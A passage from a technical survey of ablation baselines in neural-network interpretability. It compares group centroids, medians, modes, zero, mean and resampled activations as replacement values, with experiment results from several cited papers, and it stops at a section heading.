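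In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found less advantage for curves. They drew random points from different geometric models of a concept, mixed each point into a language model's activation, and had another language model grade the resulting text. The score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the text mentions the concept, how varied the mentions are, how fluent the text is, and whether it follows the instruction. For days of the week, sampling from a curve scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace centred on the mean of the concept's activations. On Qwen 3.5 4B the scores were 1.73 and 1.72, and on Llama 3.1 8B the flat subspace scored higher, with 1.81 compared with 1.71 for the curve.

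This doesn't establish that the mean is a normal state, because a jump between distant days doesn't lower this score as long as the text mentions some day, and the original activation still has some weight in the mixture. The results do suggest that the mean is a good place to centre a search. In all four models, subspaces centred on the concept's mean scored higher than the same subspaces centred on zero. For Gemma 3 1B, even sampling equally in all directions around the mean scored 1.39 over six concepts, compared with 1.59 for the best flat subspace and 1.04 for a single steering direction.

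### Giving each group its own mean

If activations form groups, a researcher can replace each one with the mean of its own group, called its centroid. Suppose group k contains a share wₖ of the activations and has mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. The total variance then splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

tr Σ = Σₖ wₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² + Σₖ wₖ tr Σₖ

Let B be the share of the variance that lies between groups. Measuring each activation's distance from its group's centroid instead of the overall mean cuts the expected squared distance from tr Σ to (1 − B) tr Σ, so the typical distance is multiplied by √(1 − B). If the groups explain 40% of the variance, the typical distance falls to 0.77 times its original value. The groups would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve it.

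B does not measure how deep the gap between groups is. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a gap six standard deviations wide accounts for only 0.9% of the variance. But if you cut a single bell curve in half at its mean, the two halves explain 64% of the variance, although there is no gap between them.

Engels and colleagues modelled Mistral's activations at the last token of 49 weekday-calculation prompts as the sum of one vector for the starting day and one for the duration. At layer 25, this sum explained 82% of the variance, and adding a circle for the answer raised that to 91%. Each answer occurs once with each starting day and once with each duration, so the variation between answer centroids is separate from the variation those two factors explain. Grouping by answer must therefore explain between 9% and 18% of the variance. The answer's centroid would be 0.90 to 0.95 times as far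 from a typical activation as the overall mean is, even though using it moves the replacement out of the gap and onto the answer circle.

Centroids also work well on curves, provided that each group covers a short stretch. Suppose activations are spread evenly around the whole circle and a researcher divides it into K equal arcs. Each arc's centroid lies at a radius of

r·sin(π/K)/(π/K)

With two arcs, this is 0.64r, well inside the circle. With seven, it is 0.97r, and the gap to r shrinks roughly as 1/K². A few groups are therefore enough for a circle, but a curved surface with several dimensions would need many more.

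### Finding groups without labels

The groups are obvious for weekdays, but most components have no such labels. The usual method for finding groups is k-means, which starts with K centroids, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a richer model, called a mixture of factor analysers. It describes the activations as a sum of K Gaussian groups, where an activation in group k has the form

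x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centroid, z is a vector of ten standard Gaussian numbers, Wₖ maps z to a shift along ten directions specific to the group, and ε is noise with a separate variance for each coordinate. Each group can therefore stretch in its own directions, whereas k-means gives only its centroid. Shafran and colleagues set the initial centroids with k-means, then adjusted all the parameters to make the training activations as probable as possible.

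They trained twelve mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 groups, on 100 million residual-stream activations each. The activations came from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B. Some groups are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others cover a theme such as film genres. Of 670 groups, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a centroid may represent only part of a concept.

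They also measured how well each method reconstructs 10 million new activations from Wikipedia. For k-means, the reconstruction is the nearest centroid, so the error is the squared distance from the activation to that centroid, divided by the number of coordinates.

| Activations | Method | 1,000 groups | 8,000 groups | 32,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | k-means | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
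| | mixture | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | k-means | 7.63 | 6.62 | 5.97 |
| | mixture | 5.43 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | k-means | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |
| | mixture | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Increasing the number of centroids from 1,000 to 32,000 brings a typical activation only 12–15% closer to its centroid, so most of the variation within groups remains.

Centroids have some practical value as locations to move activations towards. When Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a centroid, the generated text expressed the intended concept better than with the features of sparse autoencoders. The combined score for concept and fluency roughly doubled on Gemma and rose by about a third on Llama, although fluency itself was usually slightly lower. Adding the centroid as a direction instead halved the score in a test on Gemma, from 0.24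 to 0.12. The researchers never moved an activation more than 80% of the way, so the results do not show what happens when a centroid replaces the activation completely. Appapogu and colleagues, who picked the single best group for each concept, got uneven results on days of the week, with scores of 1.34 to 1.55 on three models and only 0.32 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### How many groups?

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not there are gaps between them. In the table, each doubling of K cuts the error by about 5–7%, and the rate is as high between 8,000 and 32,000 groups as between 1,000 and 8,000. The error might be expected to level off once K reaches the true number of groups, but it does not do so here, so these measurements give no reason to prefer 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 groups.

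The groups may not match any meaning a person would recognise either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted sentences from the written reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b into 12 groups by running k-means on each sentence's average activation. On a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, the match between these groups and labels for the sentences' meaning was 0.131, so the paper numbers the groups instead of naming them.

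Starting from clearly defined groups can reduce the dependence on K. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups a language model's activations by the next token in the text, then uses k-means to sort the tokens' centroids into 10, 20 or 50 categories. The total variance is the sum of the variance within tokens, between tokens of the same category, and between categories. Changing the number of categories moves variance between the last two parts but does not change the variance within tokens.

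### A centroid is still a mean

Even after activations are split into groups, each group's mean may not be typical of that group. If a group varies in many directions, its activations lie in a thin shell around its mean, with few near the mean itself.

The reconstruction errors give a rough idea of how serious this is. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the mixture, so ten directions per group account for roughly 30% of the variation around the centroids. If these are the ten directions in which a group varies most, its effective dimension is between about 11 (when nearly all of the 30% lies along one direction) and about 111 (when the ten directions share it equally and the rest is spread thinly). In a Gaussian group, a squared distance of zero from the centroid would be between 2.4 and 7.5 standard deviations below the average. Centroids in these models are therefore probably unusual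 points even within their own groups, though far less extreme than the mean of a cloud that varies equally in thousands of directions.

A group can also have gaps within it. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent ordered values by averaging the activations for each value and examining how the averages line up. It warns that the averages can form a tidy line even when the activations for each value form several clusters. This could happen with the weekday prompts. Mistral's activations at the last token depend heavily on the starting day and the duration, so the centroid for the answer "Wednesday" averages seven quite different activations, one for each combination that gives Wednesday. This centroid may lie in the middle of another circle, formed by the starting days.

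### What the choice of group reveals

Unlike the overall mean, the centroid of an input's group depends on the input. The choice among K groups can carry up to log₂K bits of information, which is about 2.8 bits for seven weekdays and 15 bits for 32,000 groups. For example, replacing an activation with the centroid for its actual next token would give the later layers the identity of the token the model is supposed to predict.

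Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that this leak can be large. They tested whether editing part of an activation could change a single fact that the model uses, such as an entity's continent, language or country. In Gemma 2 2B, edits using the full mixture scored 86%, 64% and 60% on these three facts, and edits to only the choice of centroid scored 86%, 64% and 59%. The choice of group held practically all the usable information about these facts, even though the mixtures had only 25 or 50 groups. A researcher who ablated this activation by replacing it with its own centroid would leave the information about the continent in place, and might wrongly conclude that the activation contributes nothing to questions about continents.

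Replacing an activation with its group's centroid loses more information in some tasks than in others. In a multiple-choice test where the relevant fact was the position of the right answer in the list, restricting the edits to centroids cut the score from 80% to 39%. Most of the information about position lay in the differences between activations in the same group, so a centroid would have removed much of it.

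A researcher can avoid the leak by choosing group k at random with probability wₖ, independently of the current input. This raises the expected squared distance to (1 + B) tr Σ, because the random centroid's variance around the overall mean, B tr Σ, adds to the activation's own variance, tr Σ. For groups that explain 40% of the variance, the options compare as follows.

| Replacement | Expected squared distance | Typical distance relative to mean ablation | Can lie in a gap between groups | Reveals the input's group |
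|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | tr Σ | 1.00 | yes | no |
| Centroid of the input's own group | (1 − B) tr Σ | 0.77 | no | yes |
| Centroid of a random group | (1 + B) tr Σ | 1.18 | no | no |
| Activation from a random other input | 2 tr Σ | 1.41 | no | no |

Using a random centroid also changes what the ablation measures. If the input is about Monday and the replacement is the centroid for Thursday, the later layers lose the information about Monday and receive incorrect information about Thursday. The change in the answer includes the effects of both.

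Grouping activations by token position can avoid this trade-off. Engels and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, took a separate mean at each position in the prompt. If every prompt in an experiment follows the same template, a token's position is the same in all of them and gives no information about the answer. Separate means avoid averaging the activations of, say, names with those of full stops, so the replacement does not fall in the gap between those two kinds of token. This works less well in ordinary text, because the twentieth token can be almost any word.

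Computing a separate mean for each position does not prevent the mean from falling in a gap between the activations at that position. In the weekday task, the mean at the token for the starting day averages the activations for all seven days and still lies at the centre of the circle they form.

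## Medians and modes

A researcher can use the median or mode instead of the mean as a fixed replacement for all inputs, without sorting activations into groups. The median is less sensitive to extreme values, and the mode lies where activations are densest. Either can be more typical than the mean for a single neuron, but for a whole vector they often coincide with the mean or give another state that the network never enters.

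### Three kinds of median

Half the numbers in a list lie below the median and half lie above it. The median minimises the average distance to the numbers, just as the mean minimises the average squared distance. Vectors have no natural order from low to high, so statisticians have extended the median to them in several ways.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately and puts the results together into a vector.

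The geometric median is the point m with the smallest average distance to the activations, E‖a − m‖. Unless m falls exactly on an activation, the unit vectors pointing from it to the activations cancel out:

E[(a − m) / ‖a − m‖] = 0

Each activation therefore pulls on the geometric median equally hard at any distance, whereas its pull on the mean grows with distance. There is no formula for m, so researchers use Weiszfeld's algorithm. The version in *Breaking the Block* (2025) starts from the mean, weights each activation by one over its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeats until the total distance stops falling.

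The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of activations on either side of any flat cut through it, counting those on the cut itself. A point outside the cloud has depth zero, because all the activations lie on one side of some cut through it. At the centre of a symmetric cloud, every cut leaves half the activations on each side, so the depth is one half. Minsker and Shen (2024), in *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median*, describe depth as one of the most popular ways to order data in more than one dimension.

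The table applies these definitions to the component that marks a text as English, French or German. The last column gives the share of activations that can be arbitrarily wrong before they can move the summary arbitrarily far.

| Summary | Value for the language component | Changes if the axes rotate | Changes if one coordinate is rescaled | Bad data it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | no | no | none |
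| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0, 0) | yes | no | up to half |
| Geometric median | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | no | yes | up to half |
| Deepest point | the whole triangle | no | no | up to a third, if the cloud is symmetric |

Each coordinate is 0 on two thirds of texts, so the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0). No text produces this vector. It also lies outside the triangle formed by the three real states, because the coordinates of every point in that triangle add up to 1. The median is at distance 1 from every real state, further than the mean, which is at distance 0.82.

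The geometric median equals the mean here because the three states form a symmetric triangle, but the two differ when one language becomes more common. Once English makes up about 46% of the texts, and the other two languages split the rest evenly, the geometric median is exactly (1,0,0), while the mean is (0.46, 0.27, 0.27).

Depth does not distinguish the real states from the gap. Any cut through a point in the triangle has at least one corner on each side or on the cut itself, so every point in the triangle has depth 1/3, including the mean and the three real states. Statisticians usually break such ties by taking the centre of the deepest region, which is again the mean.

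### Which medians depend on the axes

*The quarter median* points out that rotating the axes can move the coordinate-wise median. If the new axes point along (1,1,1), (2,−1,−1) and (0,1,−1), the coordinate-wise median of the language component moves from (0,0,0) to (0, ½, ½), halfway between French and German, even though the activations have not changed.

A coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes, which matters less for neurons than for the residual stream. Each neuron applies its own threshold, so its output is a natural axis. Components read the stream through matrices that can pick out any direction, so the stream's axes are partly arbitrary.

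The geometric median has the opposite weakness. Rotations don't affect it, but rescaling a coordinate does, because it changes the distances between activations. Suppose a researcher multiplies the English coordinate by 10, finds the geometric median, and divides the English coordinate of the result by 10. This gives about (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) instead of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The same procedure leaves the mean unchanged.

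The Tukey median, like the mean, is affine-equivariant, meaning it moves with the data under any shift, rotation, stretch or shear. Chen and Cherapanamjeri (2023), in *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation*, proved that when data contain outliers, requiring this property worsens the achievable error by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64. Computing the Tukey median exactly also becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions.

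### Outliers and sparse autoencoders

In the earlier example with outliers, one token in 50 had an activation 50 times as long as the others, and the mean was about twice as long as an ordinary activation. Those outliers would hardly move the geometric median, because every token pulls on it equally, however far away it is, and the outliers are only 2% of the tokens.

Researchers have used the geometric median for this purpose when training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder subtracts the same vector, called the bias, from every activation before computing features, and adds it back at the end. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) started the bias at the geometric median of the dataset, as did *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and *Breaking the Block*. Others, including *Gemma Scope* (2024), start it at zero. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*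 (2024) reports that members of the *Towards Monosemanticity* team had also switched to zero by April 2024. They wanted to lower the training loss and wrote that they had not tested every change separately, so the switch is not evidence against the median.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the mean and the geometric median in 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. In 15 of them, the two were so close that the choice did not matter. In the other four, two image models and two text models, a small fraction of tokens with extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these four, the angle between the two vectors was 44° to 73° (cosine 0.72 to 0.29).

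They then counted dead features, which don't activate on any input. If the bias is far from ordinary activations, subtracting it leaves a large offset shared by every ordinary token. The same few features then respond most strongly to every token, and the rest never activate. The table gives the share of dead features before training, at the layer of each model where the two biases differed most.

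| Model | No bias | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Simon and colleagues needed only 500 tokens to estimate the geometric median, and they got essentially identical results with the coordinate-wise median and with means that leave out the most extreme values. The geometric median is not affine-equivariant, as the rescaling example shows, but they preferred it partly because they thought it was.

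These experiments concern a starting point for training, and none of them involved replacing an activation with the median. But they show that the mean can describe ordinary tokens poorly. Mean ablation in one of the affected layers would give every token a vector largely determined by a few outliers. Layer normalisation would correct the vector's length but not its direction.

### Why a median usually stays in the empty region

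If a cloud is symmetric about its mean, all three medians equal the mean, so in the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian they are just as atypical as the mean.

The geometric median has this problem even when the cloud of activations has no symmetry. Suppose all the activations are at the same distance r from their mean. The average unit vector from the mean to the activations is then E[a − μ]/r, which is zero, so the mean satisfies the condition for the geometric median. The thinner the shell of activations around the mean, the closer the geometric median is to the mean, so the thin shell that makes the mean atypical also makes the geometric median a poor alternative.

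When activations along a single line have a gap between groups, the median can be more typical than the mean. Suppose 60% of a neuron's activations form a bell curve centred at +3σ and 40% form one centred at −3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each group. The mean is at 0.6σ, where the density is about 6% of its peak. The median is at 2.0σ, inside the larger group, where the density is 63% of the peak. But if the groups are equally common, the median is 0, in the middle of the gap.

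The geometric median loses this advantage when the activations also vary in many other directions. If we add 999 dimensions of independent noise with standard deviation σ, all the activations are about 32σ from the centre, so the geometric median moves back to about 0.6σ along the original line. The coordinate-wise median stays at 2.0σ, provided one of the axes points along the line between the groups.

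### The mode of a neuron and the mode of a vector

The mode of a neuron is the value at which the density of its activations peaks. Researchers can estimate it by sorting recorded activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. If a neuron has two peaks of similar height, a small change in the sample or the bin width can switch the estimate from one peak to the other.

A vector has two kinds of mode, which can differ. The joint mode is the point where the density of the whole vector peaks. The vector of separate modes combines the most frequent value of each coordinate. For the language component, the joint modes are the three real states, but every coordinate is most often 0, so the vector of separate modes is (0,0,0), which never occurs.

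A joint mode also has a problem as a baseline. If a researcher replaced every activation with (1,0,0), the later layers would receive a normal state, but one that represents the text as English even when it isn't. The measured effect would then include the effect of this false information, as it does with the centroid of a random group.

Joint modes are also very hard to estimate in many dimensions. Dividing each coordinate of a 20-number vector into ten bins gives 10²⁰ cells, so even a billion recorded activations would leave nearly every cell empty. Another method replaces each recorded activation with a bell-shaped cloud, adds up the clouds, and takes the peak of the sum as the mode. The location of the peak depends on the clouds' width. For a million draws from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the sum peaks at one of the draws if the clouds have a standard deviation below about 12 in each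 direction, and near the mean if the standard deviation is larger.

Even a perfect estimate of the mode would not solve the shell problem, because the joint mode of a Gaussian is its mean, and so is the vector of each coordinate's mode. A modal baseline differs from the mean only where activations are skewed or have several peaks.

### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, were the first to test a modal baseline, which they call peak ablation. They suggested that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from that value when it detects something. On this view, ablation removes information and also adds noise that grows with the distance between the replacement and the default value, so the most frequent value should be the best replacement.

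The experiment used two models that predict the next word, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, along with RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing words, and the image classifier ViT Base. The "neurons" were the individual numbers that an attention head computes before its final output matrix. In histograms, most neurons had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority did not. One neuron in RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero.

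The researchers then ablated randomly chosen neurons, 10% at a time, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. They repeated this with three random selections.

| Model and share of neurons ablated | Unaltered | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
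| ViT, 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| OPT, 90% | 55.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 5.6–7.4% |
| Mistral, 90% | 60.1% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.0–7.4% |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.3–7.6% |

Peak ablation usually did the least damage to the text models, but its advantage was small. For Mistral at 50%, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and peak ablation by 8.8, so changing the baseline avoided about 15% of the damage. A small advantage would be expected if most neurons are symmetric around zero, since all three baselines are then nearly equal. The order reversed for RoBERTa at 90%, but the network had lost most of its accuracy, so that comparison is not very informative. The differences for ViT were well within the variation between random selections.

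The poor results for resampling are partly due to how Pochinkov and colleagues did it. They took the replacement activations from text models run on random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT, and from ViT run on random pixels. These activations may be abnormal themselves, so the table doesn't show how resampling from ordinary inputs would compare.

The experiment also mixed neurons with activation distributions of all shapes. Under the hypothesis, the peak should help most for neurons with two peaks or a skewed distribution, and ablating only those neurons would have tested this directly. Even for these neurons, the peak has a drawback. For the neuron that swings between +3 and −3, a baseline of +3 at one peak changes nothing on half of inputs but moves the activation by 6 on the other half, so the average squared distance is 18, twice that of the mean.

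Setting each neuron to its own most frequent value also does not make the combination of values typical. In the component with 100 neurons that are each on for 90% of inputs, peak ablation would turn them all on, which happens on one input in 38,000.

Modal and median baselines have not become standard. When Li and Subramani checked in 2026 whether their results depended on the ablation method, they mentioned zero, mean, resample, noise and optimal baselines (constants chosen to minimise the model's loss), but no median or mode. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) checks its neuron ablations with zero, the mean and the activation on an alternative input.

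### When zero does less damage than the mean

The mean is not always a better replacement value than zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated increasing numbers of units in an 11-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Each unit was a feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it passes over the image. They fixed each ablated unit either at zero or at its average over the training set, with a separate average for each position in the grid. Setting units to zero reduced accuracy significantly less than setting them to their averages.

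Morcos and colleagues did not establish why, but they remarked that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably be very damaging. One possible explanation is that zero was the most frequent value of these units, because they were rectified linear units, which output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) gives the reasoning. If the input follows a bell curve centred on zero, the unit outputs zero half the time, and its other outputs are spread over positive values. If the input has standard deviation σ, the unit's mean output is 0.40σ, which occurs no more often than other small positive values.

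In this example, the mean is closer to the activations than zero is in squared distance, averaging 0.34σ² compared with 0.50σ². But zero is closer in absolute distance, averaging 0.40σ compared with 0.46σ, because the activation is exactly zero on half the inputs.

Real units can be silent this often. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, rectified linear neurons had zero activation on 54% of random examples when activations were rounded to a scale from 0 to 9. This rounding will have turned some small positive activations into zeros, so the true share is probably lower.

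Other experiments only partly support this explanation. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small, fully connected networks on pictures of digits and clothing, and found that zero was not always better than the mean. Zero was better for rectified linear networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. For networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the mean was sometimes better. In both cases, the outcome also depended on the layer and the order in which they removed neurons.

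Zero might also work well because of dropout. A network trained with dropout has often processed zeros in place of a neuron's real output, so its later layers have learned to handle them, whatever the neuron's distribution on ordinary inputs. Dropout can't be the full explanation, since the mean was not consistently better than zero in networks trained without it. Still, a value can be harmless because it was common in training rather than in normal use.

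Amjad and colleagues also note that fixing a neuron at a constant is the same as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, the constants that each neuron there adds to its input. If a neuron in the next layer gives the fixed neuron a weight w, fixing it at c adds wc to that next-layer neuron's bias. Fixing the neuron at zero therefore leaves the biases unchanged, while fixing it at its mean shifts each bias by the corresponding w times the mean.

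Replacing each neuron's output with its most frequent value may be the wrong choice when a researcher ablates many neurons at once. Suppose a later neuron sums the outputs of 100 independent neurons that each output 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise. The sum is usually about 10 ± 3. Replacing all 100 outputs with their mean of 0.1 gives a sum of 10, which is ordinary. Replacing them with zero, their most frequent value, gives a sum of 0, more than three standard deviations below average. For a single neuron, however, zero is exactly right on 90% of inputs and the mean is never right. A direct test would group neurons by how often they output zero and compare the two baselines within each group, ablating both small and large numbers of neurons.

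### Several bell curves in one neuron

A neuron's distribution can also depend on the subject of the text. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded the activations of individual residual-stream coordinates, which they call neurons, on texts with labels such as world news, sport, business and science. For a given label, each neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least 91% of neurons were within a 10% tolerance of a normal distribution on each of five datasets. The neurons that responded most strongly to a label had curves with different centres for different labels, and these curves often overlapped little. The curves overlapped heavily for less responsive neurons and for neurons in early layers.

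They used these curves to erase one subject at a time. For each label, they computed a neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on texts with that label. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, and compared this with setting it to zero on every input. On news articles, the range method lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 85 points on the erased subject and 6 points on the other subjects. Full ablation lowered it by 87 and 16 points. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the range method leaves the neuron unchanged whenever its activation is outside the range.

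They also measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles. Llama's perplexity was 7.0 without any intervention. Setting every activation of the chosen neurons to zero raised it by 4.6 to 5.8, and replacing every activation with a mean again did more damage, raising it by 7.4 to 8.8. Replacing only the activations within the target subject's range with a mean raised it by less than 0.7.

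If a neuron has a separate peak for each subject, its overall mean may lie between peaks, and its overall mode is the peak for one subject. But the curves for different labels may have no gap between them. Curves with nearby centres merge into a single peak, and adding more subjects tends to fill in the gaps. Haider and colleagues tested whether the curve for each label was bell-shaped. That test does not show whether the combined distribution has several peaks. A neuron could have a single peak near its mean over all news articles and still rarely take values near that mean on articles about science.

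## Activations resampled from real inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another, randomly drawn input, so the baseline is always a value that the component actually takes, unlike a mean, median or mode. But the baseline changes from draw to draw, and it may never occur together with the network's other activations on the current input.

### One draw, many draws and the average activation

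To resample-ablate an attention head on input x, a researcher draws another input x′ from the reference distribution, runs the network on x′ and records the head's activation a(x′). The researcher then runs the network on x, replaces a(x) with a(x′), runs the later layers as usual, and compares the output with the normal output on x.

Suppose x is an English text and the component marks a text as English, French or German. The later layers give probability 0.98 to the next word in the marked language and 0.01 to its translation in each of the other two. Let f(x, a) be the probability of the correct next word on input x when the component's activation is a. Three quantities are then easy to confuse.

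| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | f(x, a(x′)) | 0.98 or 0.01 |
| Average effect over many draws | E f(x, a(x′)) | 0.33 |
| Effect of the average activation | f(x, E a(x′)) | unknown, because training has not determined it |

Mean ablation measures the effect of replacing an activation with its mean. This differs from the average effect of replacing it with activations resampled from real inputs wherever the later computation is nonlinear, and computing the mean over more inputs does not remove the difference. A single resampled activation gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average effect, and averaging over n draws reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

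The measured effect of resampling also depends on whether the researcher averages losses or probabilities. Researchers usually score a model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right word. In the example, the loss is 0.02 for an English draw and 4.61 for a French or German one, which averages 3.08. Averaging the probabilities first and then computing the loss gives 1.10. Both are reasonable summaries of the effect of resampling this component.

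### Three objections to the mean

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made resample ablation the basis of a method for testing explanations of how networks work. The method starts from what researchers mean when they say a component doesn't matter for a task. They usually mean that later layers may rely on the usual spread of the component's activations, but not on which input produced which activation. Replacing the activation with one from a random input tests this claim directly, because it keeps the spread and breaks the link to the current input. The stronger claim, that later layers ignore the component's output entirely, could be tested by inserting enormous numbers, but that would wreck almost any network.

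An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to zero and mean ablation.

One argument for resampling activations instead of using their mean is that the mean may not be a plausible activation. A test of whether a component matters should otherwise leave the model working normally. If the component's activations occupy a region that excludes their mean, replacing them with the mean can make the model do better or worse than it should, for reasons unrelated to the component's role. The mean is excluded for the weekday circle, but not for a neuron whose activations form a single bell curve.

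Mean ablation can also make a component that doesn't matter look useful or harmful. Suppose a component has no influence on a model's numerical answers on any real input, but setting its activation to the mean raises the answer by 1. The activation never took that value during training, so training never corrected the error. If the right answer is 10 and the model usually guesses 11, mean ablation raises the squared error from 1 to 4, and the component looks useful. If the model usually guesses 9, the error falls to 0, and the component looks harmful. With a real activation from another input, the error stays at 1 in both cases, as it should. Mean ablation cannot fail in this way if the later computation is linear.

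The last objection is that a constant baseline removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix describes a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The model normally uses only M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, mean ablation has the same effect as dropout, so the model uses M3 and the researcher concludes that M2 did nothing. Under resample ablation, M2's output looks normal but comes from a different input, so the model performs significantly worse.

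This example is sound, but it conflicts with the previous one, where the mean caused trouble because training had never covered it. Here the mean causes trouble because training covered it thoroughly, as the signal that M2 is missing. Mean ablation correctly shows that the model can work without M2, and resample ablation correctly shows that the model uses M2 when it is present.

### Typical alone, impossible together

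A resampled activation is typical for the component considered on its own. Since x′ comes from the reference distribution, a(x′) has the same distribution as a(x), including the same rate of outliers. However, a(x′) may not fit with what the rest of the network computes on x.

Suppose two units always agree, and are both +1 or both −1 equally often. Resampling the first unit leaves the pair unchanged half the time and otherwise produces (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), which never occur on real inputs. Mean ablation of the same unit always produces a pair that never occurs, either (0, +1) or (0, −1). But the mean-ablated pair is only at distance 1 from the original, while a mismatched resampled pair is at distance 2.

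When two units agree closely but not perfectly, resampling one of them can distort their difference more than setting that unit to its mean. Suppose two Gaussian units have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Setting one unit to its mean raises this to about 1.0, and resampling it raises this to about 1.4. A later component that reads the difference therefore receives a value about seven times its usual size with the mean and ten times with resampling.

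Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between real activations will eventually produce a point outside the natural set, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the activations fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. If the activations fill the disc evenly, about one random swap in ten lands outside it.

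An impossible combination does not always affect the output. Grant and colleagues give the example of a variable that later layers use only for its sign. Replacing its value with one of the same sign from another input can create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

This problem also arises when statisticians shuffle an input variable's values across the data to measure how much a model relies on that variable. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an example with two correlated variables, only one of which affects the outcome. The data lie near the diagonal of a square, but shuffling one variable scatters the points over the whole square. A random forest, a common prediction method, then makes poor predictions in regions where it had no training data, so an irrelevant variable can look important.

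One remedy is to shuffle a variable only among cases where the other variables are similar. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this avoids most of the impossible combinations but can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated variables. For example, if one of the two units that always agree is resampled only from inputs where the other has its current value, the replacement always equals the original. The measured effect is then zero, even if the later layers depend only on the resampled unit. A review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), warns that switching to this kind of shuffling changes what the method measures.

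Causal scrubbing deliberately uses a similar restriction. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only checks whether the first number in a list is above 3. The researcher may replace its activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both lists start with a number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The model recovered 93% of its performance under a hypothesis about which heads matter, and 72% under a more detailed one about how those heads work. The team took the drop as a sign that the details were subtly wrong. But more detailed hypotheses also permit more replacements, often in several successive layers, so some of the drop could come from combinations of activations that the model never produces. One of the researchers later wrote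 that he had been wrong to think he knew what such scores mean.

### Sampling several components together

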